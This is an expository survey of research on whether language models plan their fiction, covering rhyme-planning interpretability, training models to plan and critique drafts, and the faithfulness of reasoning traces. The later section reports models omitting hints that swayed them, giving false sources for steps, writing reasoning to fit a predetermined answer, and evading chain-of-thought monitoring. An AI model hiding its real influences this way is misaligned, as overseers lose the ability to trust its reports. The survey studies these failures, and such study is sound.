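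The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led to "habit".

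The researchers could also insert a plan of their own. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". When they switched on a feature for "green" at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. In 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. For the carrot couplet, they tried the same change at other tokens, but it worked only at the line break.

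This is good evidence that the model plans both forward and backward, since changing the features for one word changed the ending and the words leading up to it. It doesn't show how often the model plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model had no plan or because their substitute network lacked the right features. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes.

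### A simpler test on 23 models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, with a method that needs no substitute network. They collected first lines ending in ten rhyme sounds. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged its activations at the end of the lines for each of those two sounds and subtracted the "-ing" average from the "-ight" average. They then added 1.5 times that difference at one token of a new line ending in "-ing".

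Given the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B, an open model from Google, continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After being steered toward a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In nearly all the models, steered lines had the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines rhymed with the first line.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the last word from the couplets' second lines and had each model complete them without the first line. The rest of the second line was then the only clue to the rhyme. All the models produced the right rhyme more often than chance, and steered lines predicted the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines predicted the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning, their term for planning in activations rather than in text, is universal and starts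 at 1 billion parameters.

### Little planning in Qwen3's couplets

Hanna and Ameisen traced features in five Qwen3 models and reached a different conclusion about couplets. The largest model, Qwen3-14B, produced a correct rhyme about 60% of the time. The larger models mostly improvised, starting the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that signal the end of a line of verse caused the models to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. When the researchers boosted those features early in the line, the models produced the rhyme more than two words early.

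When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger models by replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets their definition of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written under steering, and had the steered model finish both. If the steered version had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have completed it with that rhyme more often than the normal version. It used the new rhyme about equally often in both.

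They did find possible plans for short phrases. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" became active slightly before the word appeared, and might have produced the whole phrase "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in simple stories, only about 10% of Qwen3-14B's outputs contained the word, made sense and had wording that led up to it.

### Why the studies disagree

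| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Planning in couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for single words, at the line break | Forward and backward, in about half of poems |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models | Average activations for a rhyme sound, at the last word or the line break | Forward and backward in all models, weaker in small ones |
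| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Features for rhyme sounds, at the end of the first line | Forward in larger models, little backward |

The studies disagree more because of where the researchers intervened than because of how they defined planning, since all three look for a representation that affects both the rhyme and the words before it. The word "fright" has the sound "-ight" whether or not the model is planning, so activations at that word represent text already written. Changing them is rather like changing the word in the prompt, and the rhyme would change even if the model chose it only at the last moment. The line break has no sound of its own, so a rhyme that depends on activations there is better evidence of a plan.

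Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models take the rhyme from the line break or from the last word of the first line. They used pairs of first lines, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear", and patched activations from one into the other. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, and the models kept taking the rhyme from the last word. A probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. The patching test used only five pairs of lines, but steering on a much larger set gave the same pattern for the largest model in each family.

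Maar and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Steering at the last word worked in all 23 of their models, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. For most of the models, their evidence of forward planning is therefore compatible with improvisation.

Their evidence of backward planning is harder to dismiss, but the two tests of it measure different things. Maar and colleagues test whether a line points to the right rhyme more often than expected by chance, and a stock phrase near the end, such as "the day and the", might be enough to pass. Hanna and Ameisen test whether a steered line suits the new rhyme better than the original line does. Both results could be correct if most models prepare only the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, the parts of the network that carry the rhyme forward do have most of their influence towards the end of the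 line.

The models also differ in ways that size alone doesn't explain. Steering at the line break affects Gemma2 9B, while patching there doesn't affect a Llama model with nearly eight times as many parameters. Choosing a rhyme sound is also a smaller decision than choosing a word. When Maar and colleagues steered towards the specific words "night" or "light", the word's probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, a smaller effect than they could get with rhyme sounds.

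Lindsey and colleagues' result is therefore convincing for Claude 3.5 Haiku but not typical of the open models. Planning grew stronger with model size in both studies that tested several sizes. Today's leading models may well plan further ahead, but none of these studies tested one.

### Credit for plans that nobody can see

Switching off a model's reasoning removes the trace but leaves any planning inside the network, so a good story written without a trace could still have been planned. The finding that reasoning hardly improves short fiction could mean that short stories need little planning, or that models already plan them well enough without writing anything down. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off can't distinguish between these explanations.

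A model also doesn't necessarily follow the plan it writes down. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the sequences of moves that models considered in their traces while playing four-in-a-row, a board game. Some sequences went many moves deep, but a strategy that used only the shallow part of the search best explained the moves the models chose. A story outline may be easier to follow than a tree of possible moves, since the model can copy from it, but an outline in the trace doesn't prove that the model followed it.

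Models can also describe a method they didn't use. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total in one part of the network and working out the last digit in another. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. The model gave this explanation after answering, so it wasn't a plan, but it shows that a model can learn to do a task separately from learning to explain it.

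The trace may also follow an unwritten plan. A reader commenting on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about this research, compares faked reasoning to rhyming. The model starts from a number and finds steps that lead to it, just as it starts from "rabbit" and finds a line that ends with it. Maar and colleagues similarly count it as implicit planning when a model nudged towards a wrong answer writes an argument for it. In such cases, the steps in the trace result from the answer, so they can't explain it.

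A model can plan without writing the plan down only if it forms an answer before it writes the steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that on tasks such as deciding whether a count is odd or even, the final answer became readable in the activations only one step before the end of the chain of thought. On those tasks, the model seems to have worked out the answer by writing the steps. On tasks that depended more on understanding a text, a rough version of the answer sometimes appeared early.

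### From one line to a whole story

A plan for a couplet has to last only about eight tokens, and verse makes the target unusually clear. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guessing from token frequency.

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for plans of whole paragraphs. They took the activations of a small Llama model at a paragraph break, put them into a copy of the model that had no other text to read, and let it write. The copy's text resembled the real next paragraph almost as closely as when it was given that paragraph's first five tokens instead. The researchers also tried to reconstruct an outline of the whole answer from the activations just after the prompt. The outlines often had roughly the right subject, which could have come from the prompt, but only 24% shared even minimal details with the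 real one. Pochinkov and colleagues count any readable information about later text as planning, a standard that the fox's sentence would also meet.

The most direct evidence about stories comes from *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* by Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026). They had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each from only the prompt "Write a long story", with reasoning off in the models that have it. A language model marked the main events, about twelve per story, and labelled each as a change in a character's mind, in the relations between characters, or in the world around them. The researchers then tested whether probes could predict the types of coming events from the activations at the end of each event.

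The probes did better than guessing from overall frequencies for at least four events ahead. But some events can be predicted from the story so far, since a tale about feuding sisters will probably contain more quarrels. Jung and colleagues therefore compared the probes with predictors that used only the text. For the next event, the probes scored 0.64 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect, and beat the best of the main text predictors by 0.04 to 0.09. For later events, they had no reliable advantage. Their success at predicting later events may therefore reflect what the story has already established rather than a plan for what comes next.

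Steering could change the kinds of events in a story. In OLMo-3.1-32B, steering in one direction raised the share of events about relationships by 17 percentage points, and steering in the other lowered it by 24. Steering failed in Gemma 4, although the probes had worked best there. The researchers steered the model at every token, so the steering acted more like a standing instruction than a decision about a particular event. They do not claim that the activations at the end of one event determine the next.

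A type of event is also much less specific than a plot. For example, knowing that a relationship will change doesn't tell you that a cook will betray her brother. None of these studies shows a model representing a particular ending from the start of a story and writing towards it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the word "rabbit".

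## Does teaching a model to plan and revise improve its writing?

Reasoning models mostly learn to reason on problems with checkable answers, so they may improve only a little at fiction because they learned the wrong habits for it. Several groups have trained models to plan or revise their writing in the reasoning trace, and these models write better by most measures. But in the experiment with the most useful controls, training on better finished texts accounted for slightly more of the initial gain than training on the traces did.

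### Many subgoals, few corrections

In the R2-Write pilot, the traces for writing tasks consisted mostly of setting subgoals, with little of the checking and backtracking that helped in mathematics. Liu and colleagues count confirming that a story is in the first person as checking, and deciding to rewrite an ending as backtracking. Their other two types of step are backward chaining, which means working out what the desired result requires, and summarization, which means reviewing what is done and what remains.

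Setting subgoals hardly improved the models' writing, which is some evidence against the view that traces help by splitting up a task. A defender of the view could reply that the subgoals were poor, since planning a beginning, a middle and an end adds little to what a model would do anyway. Or the model may already divide up the work internally, which would make writing the parts down redundant. Either way, splitting up a writing task in the trace isn't enough to improve the result.

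The analysis doesn't show that more checking would improve writing, though. Mathematics and writing differ in many other ways, and a habit common in one may be useless in the other. To find out whether checking helps, researchers have to change what models do in their traces.

### Planning the next chapter of a novel

In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained a model to write better plans. The model reads a sketch of a novel's whole plot, a summary of the story so far, notes on the three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material, then writes a detailed plan. A separate story generator reads the same material and the plan, then writes the chapter. Both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, but only the planner gets further training.

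The researchers used 30 recent novels, which the models were unlikely to have seen, and kept four of them for testing. Nobody had to judge the plans. A plan earned a reward if it made the novel's real next chapter more probable, as measured by perplexity, which is a model's average uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The improvement from a plan is

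*I* = (1 − PPL(chapter | story, plan) / PPL(chapter | story)) × 100

where PPL is the generator's perplexity on the real chapter, with and without the plan. If a plan lowers it from 10 to 9.8, *I* is 2. That seems tiny, but it applies to every token, and over a chapter of 2,500 tokens it makes the whole chapter nearly 10²² times as probable. The reward then depends on the size of the improvement:

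| Improvement *I* | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.05 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 |
| 2 or more | 1 |

Before training, *I* averaged −0.06, meaning the planner's plans made the real chapters very slightly less probable. After training, it averaged 1.68 on science fiction test chapters and 0.60 on historical fiction ones.

The method assumes that a plan that makes a published chapter more probable will also lead to a better new chapter. To test this, Gurung and Lapata recruited people who work in creative writing to compare pairs of generated chapters. Each comparison in the table uses 20 pairs, each judged once. The table shows wins and losses but omits ties.

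| | Trained plan against no plan | Trained plan against untrained plan | Untrained plan against no plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 13–4 | 11–6 | 12–6 |
| Plot | 9–8 | 10–6 | 13–5 |
| Characters | 7–8 | 8–5 | 11–5 |
| Development | 9–8 | 10–5 | 11–5 |
| Creativity | 13–3 | 12–5 | 8–6 |
| Language | 12–3 | 10–7 | 8–4 |

Excluding ties, raters preferred chapters with trained plans to chapters with no plan 13–4 (76.5%), and to chapters with untrained plans 11–6 (64.7%). If raters had no real preference, results at least this good would occur about once in 40 times and once in six, respectively. So these plans probably help, but the evidence that training improved them is weak. Chapters with larger improvements in perplexity tended to win more often (a correlation of 0.33 over 60 comparisons). With a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, trained plans beat no plan only 9–8.

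Chapters written with the trained plans had a clear advantage over chapters with no plan in creativity and language, but almost none in plot, where one would expect a plan to help most. One reason may be that the synopsis already fixed the main events for every chapter. The ratings are also noisy. When three raters judged the same 20 pairs in a separate check, their agreement was only 0.06 for language and 0.21 for overall quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

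### What passes from the planner to the writer

In an ordinary reasoning model, the same network writes the trace and the story. While writing the story, it can draw on its activations at every reasoning token, so the trace could help through hidden computation, as filler tokens sometimes do. Training also changes the weights that produce the prose, which could itself improve the story. Giving the plan to a separate generator removes both possibilities, because the generator's weights never change and the planner's internal computation can affect the chapter only through the text of the plan.

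If chapters written with the trained planner's plans are better than those written with the untrained planner's, the wording of the plans must be the reason. Length is unlikely to explain the difference, since the planner's output averaged 777 words before training and 796 after.

However, the experiment tests the plan's content as a whole, and splitting the chapter into parts is only some of that content. After training, the planner also repeated much more of what it had read, and the share of new three-word sequences in its traces fell from 61% to 30%. A plan might therefore help mainly by repeating relevant facts just before the generator starts to write.

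A plan can help even when the reasoning around it doesn't make sense. For one chapter of Grady Hendrix's *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*, the untrained planner filled the first part of its trace with the phrase "source A says X", apparently copied from its instructions. It then wrote an ordinary outline, in which the girls cast a spell to pass one girl's sickness on to their doctor. That trace improved perplexity by 1.5%. The trained planner's trace improved it by 2.58%. It also contained the placeholder phrase, but followed it with specific points about the story.

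### Fewer words before the plan

In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (December 2025), Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata returned to this task and found that planners trained with the reward often drifted into generic writing advice, such as saying that the chapter is interesting. Such advice presumably makes a real chapter more probable by steering the generator towards the style of published fiction. This might also explain why the earlier raters saw more improvement in language than in plot.

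The researchers therefore subtracted half of the improvement that the same plan brought to a random chapter from another book:

reward = *I*(next chapter) − 0.5 × *I*(random chapter)

Advice that suits any novel now receives much less reward. The share of distinct words in the final plans roughly tripled, and the plans became more specific to their chapters.

They then tried to shorten the reasoning with LiteReason, which lets the model switch from words to vectors. When the model writes a special tag containing a number, a small added network turns the model's last internal state into a vector, which becomes the next input. This repeats for that number of steps, and then the model returns to words. The researchers replaced a few sentences with tags in some of the model's own successful traces, then trained the added network to make the remaining sentences easier to predict. Unlike filler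 tokens, the vectors carry results from one forward pass to the next, so the model can still do a calculation in sequence.

| Planner | Average tokens | Improvement, by the new measure |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 832 | 0.067 |
| Trained, words only | 721 | 0.666 |
| Trained with LiteReason | 193 | 0.478 |
| Trained with LiteReason's prompt but no vectors | 983 | 0.449 |

LiteReason kept 69% of the gain from training with about a quarter of the tokens. Most of the readable reasoning before a plan can therefore be cut, although some of it seems to help. The plan is still written in words because the generator needs it as input.

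The model needed almost no written reasoning for a simpler task, deciding whether a short story contained a plot hole. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 57% to 89%, with traces of about 115 tokens. Accuracy was 92% with 17 tokens when the researchers also penalised length, and 94% with LiteReason, which used six tokens, barely enough for the answer. The test set had only about 62 stories, so the difference between 89% and 94% is three stories. But the model had evidently learned to find plot holes without describing how. Language models had planted these holes in existing stories, so the model may have learned to recognise signs of the editing.

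### Learning to criticise a draft

Liu and colleagues chose to train the habits that their analysis had found missing. They reasoned that although nobody can verify beauty, a model can check a text for repetition, contradictions and missed instructions. To build training examples, they had two models work together:

1. A writer model answers a request.
2. A judge model scores the answer against a list of criteria and explains what is wrong with it.
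3. The writer restates the criticism as its own thought, in phrases such as "Wait, I found that...", and proposes a solution.
4. The writer revises the text and the judge scores it again. The program keeps this round only if the score has risen.

The process stops after at most three rounds. In the finished example, the trace contains the writer's initial thoughts, its first draft and the successful criticisms, and the answer is the final version. The trace leaves out the versions in between, so a later criticism may refer to a draft that isn't in the trace.

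In one example of such criticism from the paper, the model is planning a shopping centre's anniversary. It identifies that a celebrity appearance and a light show would need the same plaza at the same time, and moves the light show to the evening.

Qwen3-8B learned from 3,000 of these examples and then trained by reinforcement learning on 5,000 more requests. The reward had two parts. The answer score *A* was 1 if a judge preferred the model's text to a reference text, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. For the process score *P*, a language model examined each criticism in the trace. A criticism earned +1 if it identified a real problem, proposed a suitable solution and led to that change in the final text. Otherwise it earned −1. *P* was the average, and the total was

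reward = 0.25 × *A* + 0.75 × *P* if *A* is above 0, and 0 otherwise

This reward depends heavily on the trace. A text that beats the reference scores below one that loses if fewer than a third of its criticisms are good, and if all of them are bad, it gets 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. With this reward, traces became about 20% shorter than with a reward for the text alone.

### How much comes from the traces

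Qwen3-8B's score on WritingBench rose from 71.8 to 80.7 after the examples and to 83.8 after reinforcement learning. Several control runs help to show where the gain came from:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.8 |
| The final texts, without the traces | 76.7 |
| Traces and texts from a larger reasoning model | 78.8 |
| The final texts with their traces of criticism | 80.7 |
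| The same, then reinforcement learning that rewards only the text | 82.2 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning that also rewards the criticism | 83.8 |

The examples added 8.9 points, of which 4.9 came from the final texts alone and 4.0 from adding the traces. Rewarding good criticism later added another 1.6. Both the traces and the reward added more than the 0.6 points that Qwen3-8B gained from its ordinary reasoning, so what a model does in its trace probably matters more than whether it writes one.

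The 4.0 points don't necessarily come from the criticism, however. The traces also contain a complete first draft, so a model that imitates them writes the piece twice and can improve on its first attempt. No run included the drafts without the criticism, or with criticism of a different text. In the run that imitated a larger model's traces and texts, the model also learned to reason before writing, and it scored only 1.9 points lower. Its texts were different too, so even this gap can't be credited to the criticism alone.

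Reinforcement learning can also improve writing without new examples of reasoning. When Liu and colleagues applied it directly to Qwen3-8B and rewarded only the finished text, the score rose to 78.4. *POLARIS* (2026) describes a similar approach for long stories, in which a language model scores each story on 18 points and a 9-billion-parameter model learns from the scores.

A language model assigned all the WritingBench scores, and language models also wrote the criteria and supplied the feedback, so part of the gain may reflect their preferences. Three human experts agreed with about 90% of the judges' evaluations in a sample of 100 cases, but they saw the judges' scores and reasons before deciding, which makes agreement more likely. Feedback on stories is a particular concern because language models often miss the most serious problems in a text or invent strengths and errors, according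 to earlier findings cited in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Keeping only the revisions that raise the judge's score doesn't help with problems the judge has missed.

A language model classified the helpful criticisms on WritingBench. About 70% improved general quality, such as completeness, clarity or depth, 20% corrected facts or logic, and 10% brought the text into line with the request. In the anniversary plan, improving quality often meant adding detail, such as the number of security guards or a target for coupon use. Such detail makes a business plan more complete, but explaining more can easily make a story worse.

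### Traces written to fit a finished text

In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) started with good texts and searched for traces that might have led to them. Their texts included stories from Reddit and classic literature. For each one, a language model wrote a rough plan and then improved it one segment at a time, with the finished text in view. For each segment, the program kept whichever version made the finished text most probable. In symbols, it looked for

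*z*\* = the trace *z* with the lowest PPL(*y* | *x*, *z*)

where *x* is the request and *y* the finished text. This is the same measure that Gurung and Lapata used, but here it selects training examples and doesn't reward a model's own attempts. The prompts told the language model not to copy from the text and to include phrases such as "Hmm...maybe I can...".

The researchers trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 of these traces and their texts, mixed with 17,000 public examples of reasoning, mostly about mathematics, programming and science. A language model scored the results:

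| Training examples | WritingBench, average of six domains | Literature and arts only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8 | 70.6 |
| Same texts, with the rough traces | 68.0 | 65.7 |
| Traces without phrases of hesitation | 69.3 | 62.0 |
| Public examples only | 62.7 | 57.7 |

The second row is the most informative, because the texts stay the same and only the traces get worse. The score falls by nearly four points, so the quality of the traces matters. The improved traces were also longer, which might explain some of the difference. Without a run on the texts alone, the experiment can't show how much the traces contribute in total.

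Without the phrases of hesitation, the trained model relied heavily on words typical of setting subgoals, such as "first", "next" and "goal is to". Its score fell by 8.5 points in literature and arts but by only 0.5 in academic and engineering writing. This result agrees with Liu and colleagues' view that creative writing needs more than subgoals, although it comes from a single run.

How good the method is depends on the starting point. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with reverse-engineered traces scored 73.1 on WritingBench, against 71.8 for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. They used a different judge, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table above. Reverse-engineered traces may therefore teach a base model to write about as well as standard training for reasoning does.

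People can also write such traces. For *COIG-Writer*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2025) had 100 university students reconstruct the decisions that might have produced existing Chinese texts, from poems to advertisements. In blind comparisons of Chinese writing, human readers preferred a model trained on 1,665 of these examples and 20,000 general ones to a model trained only on the general ones 62.75% of the time. Their judgments are more convincing than a score from a language model. But a model trained only on the 1,665 examples did worse, winning just 35.78% of comparisons, and the mixture brought no benefit in English. This study also didn't train a model on the texts without the traces.

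### Does the trace have to be the true route?

None of these reconstructed traces records how an author worked. For the classic literature, a language model also invented the request that the text was meant to answer. The traces in R2-Write are partly fictional too, because they present a judge's criticism as the writer's own second thoughts. Models still learned something useful from all of them, so a trace can be a good training example without describing how its text was really written, as long as it makes the text easier to write.

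When the trained model writes something new, it instead produces the trace before the text, so the text can depend on it. But the model might have learned to write a plausible trace and then a good text without using the trace much. The maze experiments make this a concern, since models trained on traces from the wrong mazes did at least as well as those trained on correct ones. In school mathematics, by contrast, traces from other problems did not help. Reverse-engineered traces may be more like the mathematics traces, because the search keeps only changes that make a particular text more probable.

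To help decide between these possibilities, researchers could train one model on the texts with their own traces and another on the same texts with the traces swapped between requests. If both wrote equally well, the first model would have gained nothing from seeing each text with its own plan. If the first model wrote better, researchers could change a detail in a plan it writes for a new story, such as who steals the key, and see whether the story changes too.

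## What can a visible trace tell a reader about how a work was made?

A reader of a model's story may want to know how the model came up with it, for example whether it considered other endings or took the plot from a book. The trace might show this, but most users of commercial models never see the trace itself, and those who do can't assume that the model wrote down everything that influenced the story.

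### What users see

When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it hid the trace and showed users a model-written summary. OpenAI wanted to monitor the traces for behavior such as manipulating users. It argued that this would work only if the model wasn't trained to make its traces acceptable, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. To partly make up for hiding the trace, it taught o1 to repeat useful ideas from it in the answer.

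The main providers still hide the traces of their commercial models in late 2026. OpenAI gives developers a summary only if they ask for one. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, explains that no setting returns the raw trace. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 leave it out by default. Claude may also refuse to set out its private reasoning in the answer. Google offers optional summaries for its Gemini models.

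Raw traces are available from models that people can download and run themselves. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host its open gpt-oss models to include the raw trace unless the user opts out.

A summary is one model's account of another model's text. OpenAI's developer guide gives an example in which a model is asked for the capital of France. The summary, written in the first person, includes the idea of adding "just a hint of that charm" because Paris is known for its art and culture, but the answer is "The capital of France is Paris." A reader can't tell how closely the summary follows the reasoning model's words. With a story, a summary could leave out abandoned plots or make a messy search look like an orderly plan.

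### Does the model mention what influenced it?

A trace is faithful if it reports what the model relied on to reach its answer. A trace can be valid without being faithful, just as a novelist can give good arguments for an ending they took from a film.

Researchers often assume that chains of thought are faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them also treated the chain as a way to interpret the model.

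The standard test of faithfulness uses hints. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably changed its answer, and researchers check whether it acknowledges the hint in its trace. The score is the percentage of switched answers for which the model acknowledges the hint.

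*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measures how often reasoning models acknowledge hints included with a question. It cites a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, in which the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and found rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Small differences between models mean little, because the rate depends on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

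*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that part of the apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model gave a false account. A model can leave out the professor and still give other reasons it really used. But any omission is a problem for a reader who wants to know where an idea came from.

A user who sees only the answer clearly has much less evidence of how the model reached it than one who also sees the trace. When Young searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint, they appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. Keywords are a crude measure, since a model can mention a hint and then dismiss it.

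Models may also be less likely to mention influences that seem harmless. Young cites a logic-puzzle study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most influences on a story, such as a half-remembered plot or a phrase in the prompt, are probably more like the helpful hints, because the model can use them and has no reason to comment on them.

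### When the model needs to write the steps down

A clue that states the answer takes no working out, so the model has little need to write about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore tested harder clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems that they could not solve, together with a clue to the answer. One clue was a fake software record that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. A correct answer showed that the model had used the clue.

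METR collected 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written steps. In only three of these runs, the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

This is a relaxed standard of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The model passes because it shows the calculation, even though it gives a false source for it. Under a stricter standard, which required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even when the clues were complex. By analogy, a reader might be able to follow how a model worked out who has the key in chapter nine without learning where it got the idea of a stolen key.

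The models METR tested may also have mentioned the clues unusually often. Without special prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote a prompt that made the models use them.

A model can also leave out an important influence when it does need the trace. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, had Qwen3-8B choose among ten thyroid diagnoses using 22 facts about each patient. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace. They then removed one fact at a time and had the model write many new traces. If the model is right with probability *p*₁ when it has the fact and *p*₀ when it does not, the fact must have influenced at least

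(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of its correct answers. For example, if the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't, sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. The actual figures were at least 19% for sex and 24% for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine". According to an LLM judge, the model almost never used either fact in its written reasoning.

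The two facts affected the answer mostly through the trace, even though the model didn't discuss them there. When Bürger and colleagues kept a trace written without one of the facts and let the model use that fact only when answering, the effect was 7% of its full size for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. The facts must have changed what the model wrote about other things in the trace.

Bürger and colleagues suggest that an influence becomes visible in the trace when the model needs many consecutive forward passes to work through it, as METR's models did with the harder clues. The patient's sex doesn't need working through and can shift the reasoning slightly in many places. If the same is true of fiction, a trace should be more informative about a complicated plot than about tone or a book the model remembers. But Bürger and colleagues tested diagnosis and similar prediction tasks, with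 models of at most 31 billion parameters.

### Three conditions for giving the trace credit

Even a faithful trace may not be what produced the answer, since a model could make up its mind first and then report its reasons accurately. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, sets three conditions for treating the visible trace as the cause:

1. Changing a relevant step in the trace changes the answer in a systematic way.
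2. The same amount of computation without that content does not have the same effect.
3. The model does not settle on its answer before it writes the steps.

If the first condition fails, the text may not affect the model's output. If the second fails, the gain may come from the extra forward passes. If the third fails, the model may have made its choice internally, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with its rhymes. The hints that Hao and colleagues inserted into traces changed the models' lists, so they meet the first condition. But the researchers wrote those hints, so the experiment doesn't show when a model settles on its own answer.

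To separate the effect of the text from that of extra computation, Wang compared three ways of improving a model's answers with equal resources: changing the text, changing the activations and adding computation. Changing the activations worked best on school mathematics, by 1.9 percentage points over the next best method. Adding computation worked best on harder mathematics that needs a lot of search, by 3.4 points. Changing the text worked best, by 2.3 points, on questions that require several documents, where the system had to follow its written search plan.

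Wang concludes from this and earlier work that researchers should study activations by default and treat the text as the cause only in special cases. The margins are small for such a broad recommendation. The activations at each token also depend on the text the model has already written, so the two are hard to separate completely.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) instead treats the written steps as the natural place to study a model's reasoning. It defines reasoning as a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on what the search has found so far, and a single forward pass can't keep searching until it succeeds.

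They also argue that a correct answer alone is weak evidence of reasoning. In a multiple-choice question about where Sammy might go if he wants to be "where the people were", a model can pick "populated areas" by association. Anyone can check the steps in a written trace.

Their argument is convincing for problems that need a long search, such as a hard crossword, and METR's results support it. But a model can depend on its trace and still leave important things out of it, as happened in the thyroid cases. Nwadike and colleagues allow for this, since they want researchers to measure faithfulness and validity rather than assume them.

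The two positions are closer than they seem, because Wang accepts that the text causes the answer when a system forces the answer to depend on it. Gurung and Lapata's novel planner is a creative example, since it could influence the chapter only through the text of its plan. When one model writes both the trace and the story, a reader can't be sure that the story depends on the trace.

### A theory of good writing from 30 traces

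Moëll (2026) used traces to find out what a model values in literature in *What is Good?*. DeepSeek-R1 rated 30 texts, five from each of six levels ranging from the openings of famous novels to posts on the anonymous forum 4chan. The model guessed each text's level, getting 24 right, and scored its prose, depth, craft, voice and impact from 1 to 10. Moëll then analysed the traces, which totalled 36,663 characters, or roughly 200 words per text.

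Moëll concludes that R1 values intention more than correctness. R1 used words such as "masterful" and "controlled" in its traces on the best texts, and "casual" and "limited" in those on the weakest. It gave news reports only 6 out of 10, although they were clear and accurate. But part of this theory comes from R1's scores, not its traces. Moëll ranks craft as the most important quality because its scores differed most between the top and bottom levels, by 5.2 points, while scores for voice differed least, by 3.1.

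To test the theory, Moëll rewrote five famous passages in six ways and had R1 score every version in five separate runs.

| Change to the passage | Average loss (points out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Simpler words | 0.41 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 |
| Short sentences of even length | 1.99 |
| Neutral voice | 2.34 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 |
| All of these | 5.64 |

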